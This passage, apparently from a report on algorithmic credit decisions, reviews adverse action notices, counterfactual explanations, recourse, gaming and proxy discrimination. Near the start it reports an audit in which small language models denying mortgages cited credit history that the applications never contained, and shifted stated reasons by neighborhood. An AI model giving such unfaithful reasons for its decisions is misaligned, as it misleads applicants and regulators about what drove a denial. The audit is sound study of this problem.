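| Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | Denials citing "other" | 51.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | Applications denied | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | Denials citing collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | Denials citing credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |

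The last row is direct evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. The applications given to the models contained no information about credit history, so it cannot have been a factor in any denial. Yet it appeared among the finance model's stated reasons in nearly half of its denials even for the White tract versions. A lender that copied this reason into a notice would be citing something it had never considered, which Regulation B forbids. The applicant might spend months repairing a credit record that had nothing to do with the denial.

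The models always gave the same output for the same prompt, so if a model denied one version in a pair and approved the other, the neighborhood made the difference. Yet none of the nine codes mentions the neighborhood. Collateral might cover it if the model treated homes there as worse security, but the other specific codes could not. The applicant would get plausible financial reasons but not the fact that changed the decision.

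Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help and sometimes made the reasons worse. When instructed to avoid discrimination, Qwen2.5-7B gave the minority-tract versions fewer specific reasons and cited "other" more often. For Black tracts in Illinois, "other" appeared in 68.1 percent of denials, compared with 41.7 percent for the White-tract versions. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap in denial rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the model then cited credit history more often for the minority-tract versions, which it had not done before.

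The models' codes also overlapped little with the real lenders' codes. On average, a model and a lender shared only 21 to 40 percent of the codes that either chose. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the lenders had information that the models lacked, and a model's reasons for a denial could differ from a lender's.

These gaps may not be the same size in the systems that lenders use. All four models are small and far less capable than the best current ones, and the prompts were not in the format that most of the four were trained on. The prompts stated the tract's minority share, which a lender would have no good reason to do. They also left out credit scores, savings and job history, so the models may have relied on the neighborhood more than they would have with a complete file.

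A lender could catch some false reasons by having software reject any code without a matching input. That would remove the invented credit histories but not the unequal use of collateral, because the prompts included the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. It would be safer to select the factors by another method and use the language model only to phrase them. A person or a program could then check each sentence against the factor it is supposed to describe.

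### What readers understand

An accurate notice can still fail if its reader cannot use it to judge the decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, in an experiment with 8,860 adults. Each participant accepted or challenged the same five invented credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. One refusal resulted from incorrect data, one from a single factor that outweighed everything else, and one from a failure to consider relevant factors.

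The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four types of explanation. The first was an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, without any indication of what had mattered. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. The third added averages for past applicants and the source of each item to that list, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of correct answers with the data overview and the change, in percentage points, with each of the others:

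| | Data overview | Factors | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One factor outweighed the rest | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The list of factors is the closest of the four to a US notice, although it contains more detail than US law requires. It made people slightly better at noticing incorrect data and much better at identifying the most important factor, but it also made them more likely to accept a bad rule. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 solely because of a debt collection account. Among people who saw the data overview, 77 percent challenged that refusal, compared with 59 percent of those who also saw the factors and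 the rule.

All four groups did about equally well at accepting the correct refusal, so the people who saw only the data were not just more inclined to object. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense, though the experiment did not test this explanation. The experiment did show that readers' confidence is a poor measure of a notice's quality, since people given more detailed explanations felt surer and made more mistakes.

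Whether the algorithm's reasoning contained an error also depended partly on the researchers' definition. They counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own simplified prediction of missed payments, but a real lender might have had other grounds for refusing. Incorrect data was the only kind of error that participants could check for themselves.

More than nine in ten participants caught that error, which suggests that notices can expose mistakes as Congress hoped in 1976. But the participants had the applicant's true details in front of them, and the false entry was a debt collection account, so most people would know whether they had one. Few people know how regular their phone use has been or how a bank's software has labeled their transactions, so most could not tell whether a reason based on either was wrong.

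## Counterfactual explanations and what people can do with them

A refused applicant may care less about which factors counted than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have reversed it. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A lender can give this kind of explanation without describing its model.

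### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The income example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR. Their method resembles training in reverse. When developers train a model, they keep the data fixed and adjust the model's weights until its predictions match the known outcomes. To find a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and adjust one applicant's data. The software looks for the altered record x′ that solves

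min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, x′ is the altered record, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and d is the distance between the two records. The software solves for x′ with a given λ, then raises λ and solves again until the altered record scores close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer. The different answers can serve as alternative explanations.

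*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) still introduces the subject with this formula and notes that other researchers have added constraints, such as requiring that the person be able to make the changes.

The formula does not settle how to measure distance, and there is no natural exchange rate between a thousand pounds of income and a year in the job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies, then adding up the results:

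d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between people's values for that input and the input's median value. Adding up absolute changes, instead of their squares, tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few inputs, which makes them easier to explain.

To show how much the distance matters, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given one student with a poor prediction an average one:

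| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Every row uses the same model and the same student. With the unscaled distance, the advice is to get an impossible grade average, because a change of five grade points is a smaller distance than a change of sixteen exam points. The advice concerns only the exam when the recommended distance is used.

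The recommended distance divides by each signal's median absolute deviation. For a yes-or-no signal, that deviation is zero unless exactly half of all people show the signal, which leaves the distance undefined. A lender that scores behavior therefore needs another measure, and the simplest is the number of signals that have to change.

### Removing behaviors until the decision flips

David Martens and Foster Provost had already developed a method that counts changes in this way. They designed it to explain why software assigned a document to a category, but it also suits behavioral records, which have thousands of possible entries and very few for any one person. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes and tests it. The method considers only the behaviors in a person's record and "removes" one by scoring the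 record as if that behavior had never happened. An explanation is a set of behaviors whose removal reverses the decision.

Trying every possible set guarantees the smallest explanation but takes far too long. For one user who had watched 34 films, the search took almost two hours to find a set of six films that had led a model to classify the user as male. For a user who had watched 151 films, the computer ran out of memory once it had more than 20 million combinations to check.

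Martens and Provost's method, called SEDC, takes a shortcut:

1. Remove each behavior on its own and recalculate the score. If one removal reverses the decision, that behavior is the explanation.
2. If none does, keep the removal that moved the score furthest toward the other decision. Try removing each of the remaining behaviors along with it.
3. If the decision still stands, extend the most promising set by one more behavior, and continue until the decision flips or the search reaches a preset limit.

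For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, SEDC always finds the smallest possible set because it removes the largest contributions first. It can fail when inputs interact. If either of two behaviors is enough to keep the score high, removing just one doesn't change the score, so testing them one at a time doesn't show that removing both would lower it. When no removal changes the score, SEDC picks a behavior at random and continues from there.

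Ramon and colleagues compared SEDC with two methods of their own, LIME-C and SHAP-C. These first rank a person's behaviors with LIME or SHAP, then remove them from the top of the list until the decision flips. The researchers used 13 datasets, ten of behavior and three of text. None involved credit, and most of the behavioral ones involved predicting gender. The table gives the average share of decisions for which each method found an explanation of at most 30 items:

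| Method | Weighted-sum models | Nonlinear models |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| LIME-C | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| SHAP-C | 97.2% | 89.3% |

SEDC did worst on nonlinear models because it sometimes reached its limit of 50 rounds. On Facebook data it explained only 70 percent of a neural network's decisions, compared with 93 percent for LIME-C. SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time below one second on every dataset, but a few of its explanations took minutes. LIME-C and SHAP-C never took more than about nine seconds. The researchers preferred LIME-C overall because its performance varied least.

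The explanations were also short. People in the dataset with the longest records had about 229 recorded behaviors each. For the weighted-sum model, reversing a prediction typically required removing only three behaviors if they were the right ones, but 29 if they were chosen more or less at random. A model can use thousands of inputs and still depend on only a few of them for a given person. The same may not be true of credit, because a few films or web pages may reveal someone's gender much more clearly than any few habits reveal whether they will repay a loan. In the South American phone data, even the strongest indicator was only weakly related to default. A lender could run SEDC on its own refusals to find out whether they depend on a few behaviors or many.

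### Large attributions and decisive inputs

Attribution divides a score among the inputs, but an applicant wants an explanation of the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, demonstrate the difference with an invented model. It has three yes-or-no inputs, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and calculates

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

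Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant with all three inputs scores 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C therefore comes first in the list of reasons, but it can never affect a decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 even without C, and if both are absent, C adds nothing. The applicant can reverse the refusal only by removing both A and B. A notice that listed C first would correctly identify the largest contributor to the score but give the wrong reason for the refusal.

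The lender could instead attribute the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. A and B would then get one half each, and C would get nothing. The shares would be the same if the lender refused only people who have both A and B, although removing either one would then be enough for approval. An applicant who sees equal shares for A and B therefore cannot tell whether they need to change one of them or both.

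The same thing happened with real loan records from the lending platform Lending Club. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on 12 ordinary inputs and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a default risk above 23 percent. For one refused applicant, they treated only the loan amount and income as changeable, and SHAP gave each a share of one half. Changing either one to the average would have led to approval. When the researchers lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but SHAP still gave each a share of one half.

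Attributions can also be unreliable when a person has many recorded behaviors, because the software has to estimate them from a sample of combinations of those behaviors. In another simulation, an advertiser used Facebook likes to target people over 50, and the model wrongly selected a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. SHAP was run five times to list the three most important pages. The lists named eight different pages in total, and only Paul McCartney's was on all five. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and always gave the same result, which included five explanations of one page each. Removing the like for any one of those five pages, such as Paul McCartney's or Elvis Presley's, would have kept the advertiser from targeting this user.

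Those explanations were short partly because the case was so close. The model estimated a 42 percent probability that the user was over 50, and the cutoff was 41.1 percent. Removing any one of five pages was enough to change the decision, so it would be misleading to present one of them as *the* reason.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on the choice of a reference. The software has to replace an input with another value, and a loan amount or income can't be set to "absent." One Lending Club applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, and reducing the loan to the average would have reversed the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced each input with the value they would expect for an otherwise similar applicant who was approved. Compared with those values, the loan was only $123 too large, but the applicant's income was $32,568 too low, and income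 became the only explanation.

### 3,060 equally small explanations

Removing any four of the applicant's 18 signals would have reversed the example lender's refusal, but removing only three would not. The lender can therefore give 3,060 true explanations of the same size, one for each possible set of four.

SEDC would find one of them after calculating at most 66 scores. But all the remaining signals would tie in every round, so the software would have to break the ties arbitrarily. If it always took the first signal in the lender's database, applicants would keep hearing about the same few behaviors just because they were stored in the leftmost columns.

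A notice with four principal reasons would look just like one of these counterfactual explanations, but only by coincidence. An applicant with 19 signals might also receive four reasons, correct all four, and still be over the limit with the remaining 15.

Whether an explanation helps depends on recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things within their power. Suppose the applicant can change only three of the 18 signals. The others might come from a night job, a cheap phone they cannot afford to replace, and purchases already in the lender's records. This applicant has no recourse, even though every signal the lender could name did count against them.

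An applicant who can change five of the signals has recourse, but only five of the 3,060 sets consist entirely of signals that this applicant can change. A lender that picked a set at random would give this person usable advice about once in 600 times. Even for someone who can change ten signals, the chance is only 7 percent. Listing all 18 signals and saying that the applicant needs to remove any four would be far more helpful, because applicants know which signals they can change and could choose for themselves.

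### From a changed input to a real action

Counterfactual advice is less practical than it sounds, even for familiar inputs such as income. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind it that are often false.

Counterfactual explanations often assume that changing an input corresponds to a clear action. A loan applicant told to earn more might find a better-paid job, but starting a new job resets their length of employment, and the lender might refuse them again for that. An applicant who waits for a raise increases both their income and their length of employment, and may need less extra income than the explanation stated. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, describe a solution by Karimi and colleagues, who recommend actions instead of new input values. Their method uses a causal model to predict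 how each action would change the inputs, and limits the effort the actions require.

Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model because they considered such models very hard to build and explain, and unnecessary for someone who only wants to check their data for mistakes. Their argument is reasonable when counterfactuals are used to find errors, but weaker when the lender is giving advice. A causal model would be particularly hard to build from behavioral data. Even the researchers who studied the furniture shop did not establish why Android users defaulted more often.

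Another assumption is that a lender can compare different changes by looking at its data. Depending on the customers in its records, one lender might treat a year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another might treat it as equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant, who may be able to work more hours easily or not at all.

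Counterfactual explanations also don't account for the rest of a person's life. An applicant who could move to a job with better health insurance would be foolish to stay only to build up time in their current one. And because an explanation leaves out inputs that don't need to change, an applicant may make one of them worse by accident. Someone told to earn more and owe less may take a better-paid job without knowing that the lender also counts time in the job.

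The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, that increasing an input always pushes the result in the same direction, and that there are only two outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the required change may be different by the time an applicant has made it. A model might also favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so an applicant could wait too long. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that would earn an applicant an expensive loan may not be the ones that would earn a cheaper one. The lender chooses which loan to describe, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could choose the most profitable one.

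A lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans, but this would seriously intrude on their privacy. It could instead offer many counterfactuals and let people choose, but this would gradually reveal the model. Advice that concentrates on what is easy to change also risks leaving out the most important reason for a refusal, if that reason is something the applicant cannot alter. Principal reasons are better suited than counterfactuals to telling people what the lender held against them.

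### Whether any change would help

A search that finds no counterfactual does not prove that there is none. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solved this problem for models that are weighted sums. For a person with record x, their software finds the action a that solves

min cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = approve  and  a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes that a person with features x can make. It excludes, for example, getting younger, giving up a doctorate or holding half a credit card. The software uses integer programming, a standard technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, to find the easiest permitted change or prove that none exists. In the researchers' experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

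People can lack recourse for ordinary reasons. If applicants can freely change every input and the model approves at least some people, everyone has recourse. But a single fixed input, such as age, can leave some applicants without it. So can a stricter cutoff or an unlucky combination of fixed characteristics. Recourse can also be possible in theory but not in practice, for example if someone earning $50,000 would need to earn $1 million.

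Ustun and colleagues suggest that lenders add a list of workable changes to the adverse action notice. In their hypothetical example, it would be enough for the applicant to go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. Such a notice is much more useful than one that gives "too many obligations" as the reason, though it would have all the problems that Barocas and colleagues describe.

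In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often the usual kind of notice gives applicants no way to get approved. An input's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that input alone that would reverse the refusal. Suppose an applicant has three existing loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor would also reverse the refusal, so that input scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

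The researchers trained models on three public credit datasets and generated notices with up to four reasons. These are the results for gradient boosting, as percentages of refused applicants:

| Dataset | No change would help | One input would be enough | Only a combination would help | No SHAP reason would be enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
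| German credit | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

The last column is alarming, but the causes differ between the two datasets. In the home-equity data, the main obstacle was the model, since only a quarter of refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing one input. SHAP identified such an input for most of that quarter. In the German data, two-thirds of applicants could have reversed the decision with a single change, but SHAP identified one for fewer than 1 percent. Most of that dataset's inputs are things people cannot change. Restricting SHAP to the changeable inputs helped, but more than two-thirds of the German notices still listed no input that would have reversed the decision if changed alone.

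These figures are also best cases, since the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone in that position, not those that are merely unaffordable.

The size and direction of the change, which notices often omit, were sometimes strange. The model rejected one applicant who was using 99 percent of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66 percent, rejected them at 55 percent, and approved them again below about 50 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. No sensible lender would advise an applicant to earn less, and the one-directional models that Nair and colleagues recommend would prevent this result.

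Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders select reasons by their responsiveness scores. If no change would help an applicant, the lender would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. Withholding it would be hard to reconcile with US law, which entitles every refused applicant to the principal reasons for the decision. People without recourse may need those reasons most, because their only options are to correct a mistake or challenge discrimination.

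The scores would not help the example lender either. Removing any one of the applicant's 18 signals leaves 17, so every signal scores zero and the lender would have no signal to name, even if the applicant could easily change four of them. Cheon and colleagues recognize that reversing some refusals requires changing several factors together, and suggest warning those applicants that changing one factor at a time will not work.

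### Opposite advice for similar applicants

Fokkema and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some models allow no explanation method to be both robust and recourse sensitive. A method is robust if a small change in a person's record never makes the explanation change abruptly. It is recourse sensitive if the explanation always points toward a change that is within the person's reach and would give them a good enough result, if such a change exists. For these models, a recourse-sensitive method will sometimes give very different advice to people with nearly identical records, who would expect nearly identical advice.

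Suppose a lender approves loans of up to $4,000 and loans of $10,000 or more, but refuses amounts in between, and applicants can change their request by at most $4,000. Someone who asked for $5,000 can get approval only by asking for less, because adding $4,000 would still leave the request below $10,000, while someone who asked for $9,000 can get approval only by asking for more. Somewhere between $5,000 and $9,000, the advice has to switch from "less" to "more", and two applicants whose requests differ by one dollar could receive opposite advice. If the advice changed gradually instead, at some amount it would be to change nothing, and that applicant would still be refused.

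The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations. It claims less than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that some models are problematic, not that all are. Models that use weighted sums can avoid the problem. At the example lender, removing a signal always helps, so advice never has to reverse direction. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people several options at once. In the loan example, an applicant in the middle could learn that either a smaller or a larger request would work.

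Contradictory advice of this kind would be true for both applicants, so it does not make an explanation unfaithful. It matters more when the same person receives contradictory advice after their record changes. An applicant who asked for $6,900 and was told to ask for less might apply again for $7,100 and be told to ask for more, and would have good reason to doubt both notices.

### Gaming the score

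Some changes make an applicant more likely to repay, while others change only what the lender sees. Paying off a debt leaves a person with fewer obligations. Typing one's name with capital letters has no effect on the ability to repay, but with the furniture shop's weights it could turn a refusal into an approval. If all buyers learned this and capitalized their names, capitalization would no longer help predict who repays.

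Gaming means improving a score without becoming a better risk. Barocas and colleagues regard it as a special case of the gap between a model's inputs and people's actions. The lender names an input and expects people to improve it in a certain way, but they may improve it in a different way. For example, a business owner who needs more regular income could win a steady customer, or could move the same money between two accounts every month.

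The easier a signal is to change, the better it looks as recourse and the less useful the change is to the lender. If the example lender's applicant removes four signals by applying in the daytime and making a few purchases elsewhere, the estimated risk falls from 23.1 to 16.8 percent and the lender approves the loan. But if those habits never affected repayment, the applicant is just as likely to default as before.

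Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight studied this problem in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). To imitate digital lending, they built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to a model's assessment of that use. Participants could earn more by changing their behavior, and some of them learned the decision rule. The researchers used people's responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to change, then trained a model that anticipated those responses. When participants knew the rule, this model made better decisions than one trained in the usual way.

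This is a good answer to lenders who say they must keep their models secret to prevent gaming. But the stakes were app payments, and people who badly need a loan might try harder. A model designed to anticipate gaming also relies more on behaviors that are hard to change, which may leave honest applicants with fewer ways to improve their scores. Ustun and colleagues similarly note that fixed inputs can protect a model from manipulation but can also deny people recourse.

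Gaming also complicates a proposal to make counterfactual explanations binding. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that a lender should have to approve anyone who makes the changes it named, even if it has since retrained its model. That seems fair when an applicant has spent a year paying off a debt on the lender's advice. But if the advice was to drop four habits unrelated to repayment, the example lender would have to approve an applicant whose risk of default was still 23.1 percent.

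## Proxies for protected traits, and whether reasons reveal them

A notice can accurately name a behavior without revealing that it predicts default only by tracking a protected trait, such as age or race. Tests that compare many decisions can reveal more, but a refused applicant cannot run them.

### What makes a signal a proxy

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people mean different things by it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys uses of the term and concludes that it covers a cluster of related concerns with no single clear definition. Some definitions depend on statistics, some on causes and some on the decision maker's intent.

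Phone type is a useful case for comparing them. At the German furniture shop, Android users defaulted more often than iPhone users, most likely because they had lower incomes. Where incomes differ by race, phone type may differ by race too. The shop's data do not include race, so the comparison here assumes a market where Android phones are more common in one racial group than in another.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) say proxy discrimination requires that a neutral practice disproportionately harm a protected group, and that its usefulness to the decision maker come at least partly from its correlation with the protected trait. Prince (2020) gives examples in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*. Facebook likes might help a life insurer predict mortality because they reveal race, and visits to a men's clothing store might help a car insurer predict claims because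 they reveal gender.

One way to apply this definition to phones is to compare people of the same race. If the gap in default rates between Android users and other borrowers is as large within each racial group as it is overall, phone type's predictive power does not come from race, though the lender's use of it may still have a disparate impact. If the gap disappears within each group, all of that predictive power comes from race. Real data would probably fall somewhere in between, so it matters how much of the power must come from race for a variable to count as a proxy. The lending company Upstart, in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, counts a variable as a proxy only if its predictive power comes "mostly" from its correlation with a protected trait. A variable that got a third of its predictive power from race would be a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition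 but not under Upstart's.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts et al., 2024) restates Prince and Schwarcz's definition in causal terms. The proxy predicts the outcome because the protected trait affects the outcome, possibly through something the lender cannot observe. Suppose discrimination has lowered the incomes of one group, and low income leads to default. If phone type only reveals an applicant's race, and race makes a low income more likely, the lender is judging the applicant by their group. This is not so if phone type reveals the applicant's own income. Training a model on phone type and defaults does not show which case applies. The lender could avoid the question by verifying each applicant's income, since phone type would then add little to the prediction in either case.

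*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as occurring when part of a model, either a single input or a calculation that combines several, is associated with a protected trait and causally influences the outcome. To measure influence, the researchers replace that part's result with the result for another randomly chosen person and see how often the decision changes. Why a signal predicts default does not matter under this definition. Phone type meets it if it tracks race closely enough and changes enough decisions, even if it does so only by revealing income.

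Kilbertus and colleagues start from a diagram of causes. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), a proxy is something that the protected trait influences and that people have chosen to label a proxy. Here race influences income, income influences the choice of phone, and the phone influences the score. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) writes the requirement as an equation, which for phones is

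P(score | do(phone = Android)) = P(score | do(phone = iPhone))

The "do" means that someone changes the phone and leaves the applicant's other circumstances alone. A model that gives the two phones different weights will normally fail this test. But the result depends on how people classify the variables. Kilbertus and colleagues also define "resolving" variables, through which people accept the trait's influence as fair. If the lender persuades everyone that income is a resolving variable, the same model passes the companion test, because race affects phone choice only through income. Both tests also require a correct causal diagram, which nobody has for most behavioral signals.

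| Does scoring phone type count as proxy discrimination? | If it reveals the applicant's own income | If it reveals only the applicant's race |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | No | Yes |
| Datta and colleagues | Yes, if association and influence are large enough | Yes, on the same condition |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes, if people label phone type a proxy | Yes, on the same condition |

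A notice that gives "operating system of your device" as a reason would be identical in both columns.

### Why deleting the trait fails

The simplest safeguard is to keep race out of the data. A cautious lender might also remove obvious proxies such as zip code, although *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that a programmer who wants to remove every proxy must first decide what counts as one. The bigger problem is that many signals can together reveal race even when each reveals little alone.

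Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and a signal appears in 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B. Someone who guesses an applicant's group from this signal will be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With ten such signals, independent within each group, the best guess is right about 84 percent of the time, and with fifty, about 99 percent. Removing one of the ten signals lowers accuracy only from 84 to 82 percent, so a lender that checks and deletes signals one by one may see little benefit until most of them are gone.

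A model that is trained to predict default will use this information without anyone asking it to. Suppose that 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B default, and that the signals make no difference within either group. If the lender recorded each applicant's group, the model would need nothing else. Without that record, the best available prediction depends on how many of the ten signals an applicant shows:

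| Signals shown, out of ten | Probability of belonging to group A | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 36% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 87% | 18.7% |
| 8 | 99% | 19.9% |

The model has almost restored the two group averages, but it also makes a new kind of mistake. A member of B who happens to show eight signals gets a predicted risk of 19.9 percent, although their actual risk is 10 percent.

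Behavioral records can predict protected traits accurately. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used Facebook likes to distinguish Black from White Americans, with an AUC of 95 percent. That is far higher than the furniture shop's AUC of 69.6 percent for predicting default from a digital footprint. Facebook likes are unusually rich in cultural information, so a lender's records of phone use or transactions may reveal less.

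Research on mortgages suggests that a more powerful model can affect racial groups differently even without reconstructing race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change to machine learning. The paper attributed this mainly to the new model's greater flexibility in fitting the relationship between the inputs and default, and less to its ability to work out race. But the study used ordinary mortgage data, and a model with thousands of behavioral inputs has much more information from which to reconstruct race.

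Deleting inputs can have little effect on the gap between groups and can sometimes widen it. Gillis and Spiess (2019) found this in *Big Data and Discrimination*, where they used real mortgage data to simulate a lender that sets prices. The gap could widen if, for example, irregular income were a sign of financial trouble in one group but an ordinary feature of seasonal work in another. A model given group membership could learn the difference, while a model without it would penalize irregular income in both groups. Gillis and Spiess argue that existing law, which developed to control the discretion of loan officers, offers little guidance for algorithms that use many factors.

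### Two groups at the example lender

Suppose ten of the example lender's forty signals are of the kind just described, appearing in 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, while the other thirty appear in 35 percent of both. The signals are now independent only within each group. Among all applicants, any two of the ten have a correlation of about 0.09, which an analyst could easily overlook.

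The average member of A shows 10 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.35 = 16.5 signals, and the average member of B shows 13.5. The standard deviation is about 3 in both groups. The lender refuses anyone with 15 or more, so the normal approximation gives

- refused in group A: P(Z > (14.5 − 16.5) / 3.04) ≈ 75%
- refused in group B: P(Z > (14.5 − 13.5) / 2.99) ≈ 37%

If the lender's weights are right for both groups, the average risk of default is 21.0 percent in A and 16.5 percent in B. The cutoff falls between these averages, so a 4.5-point difference in risk leads to a 38-point difference in refusal rates.

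The lender's notices don't mention the group, since it is not in the model, and they would probably not mention the ten signals responsible for the gap either. Under both methods in the CFPB's commentary, a signal counts for less if it is common among the people the lender compares the applicant with. Among applicants who just pass, with 14 signals, each of the ten appears in about 40 percent and each of the other thirty in about 33 percent. Each of the ten therefore adds 0.060 to a refused applicant's shortfall, while each of the others adds 0.067. Anyone with 18 signals has at least eight of the others, so a list of four reasons would come entirely from the thirty signals that do not contribute to the gap.

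If the ten signals had weights of about 0.112 instead of 0.1, they would move to the top of the list. But even then, the notice would list a behavior without showing that it is twice as common in one group.

### What a single notice can expose

A notice can expose discrimination when the lender admits to it. A lender that openly scores applicants on sex must either list sex as a reason, which gives the applicant evidence of discrimination, or lie. The duty to give reasons probably deters discrimination most in this case, because the lender can see the problem before sending any notices.

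A notice can also expose a pretext. If a loan officer turns someone down because of their religion and gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant may know that a colleague with the same salary got the same loan. The applicant needs a reason they can check and someone to compare themselves with. A lender that gave "regularity of phone use" as a pretext would be much harder to catch, since hardly anyone could show that the reason was false.

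The example lender refuses every applicant with 18 signals, whether they belong to group A or group B. It does not use the trait openly, and every reason on its notices is true. The disparity appears only in the totals for the two groups, which no applicant sees. A regulator who collected every notice would find similar reasons in both groups, but counting the notices would show that A received twice as many.

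Reasons can occasionally reveal a pattern that isn't visible in the decisions. The language model Mistral-7B denied mortgages at similar rates in minority and White areas, but it gave "other" as the reason far more often in one of the minority samples. Finding this difference also took thousands of paired applications.

### Tests across many decisions

The most basic test compares approval rates. The example lender approves about 25 percent of A and 63 percent of B, a ratio of 0.40. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for employment decisions in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 was a warning sign. A lender or regulator can use a low ratio to decide where to look, but it does not explain the gap or establish that it is unjustified.

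This test requires knowing who belongs to which group. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts estimate it from other information. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict the missing trait from the remaining data. They aim for predictions good enough that a developer can use them in place of the real trait to make another model fairer and get the same result. The same kind of inference that lets a model reconstruct a deleted trait also lets analysts measure the resulting gap between groups, although errors in the estimates can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

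A better comparison takes differences in risk into account. NCRC, a coalition of community organizations, reports that the denial rate is 2.9 percentage points higher for Black mortgage applicants than for White applicants with similar credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and debt-to-income ratios. The result depends heavily on what the analyst holds constant. At the example lender, an audit that compared only members of A and B with the same model score would find no gap, because the lender treats equal scores equally, and it would clear almost any automated system for the same reason.

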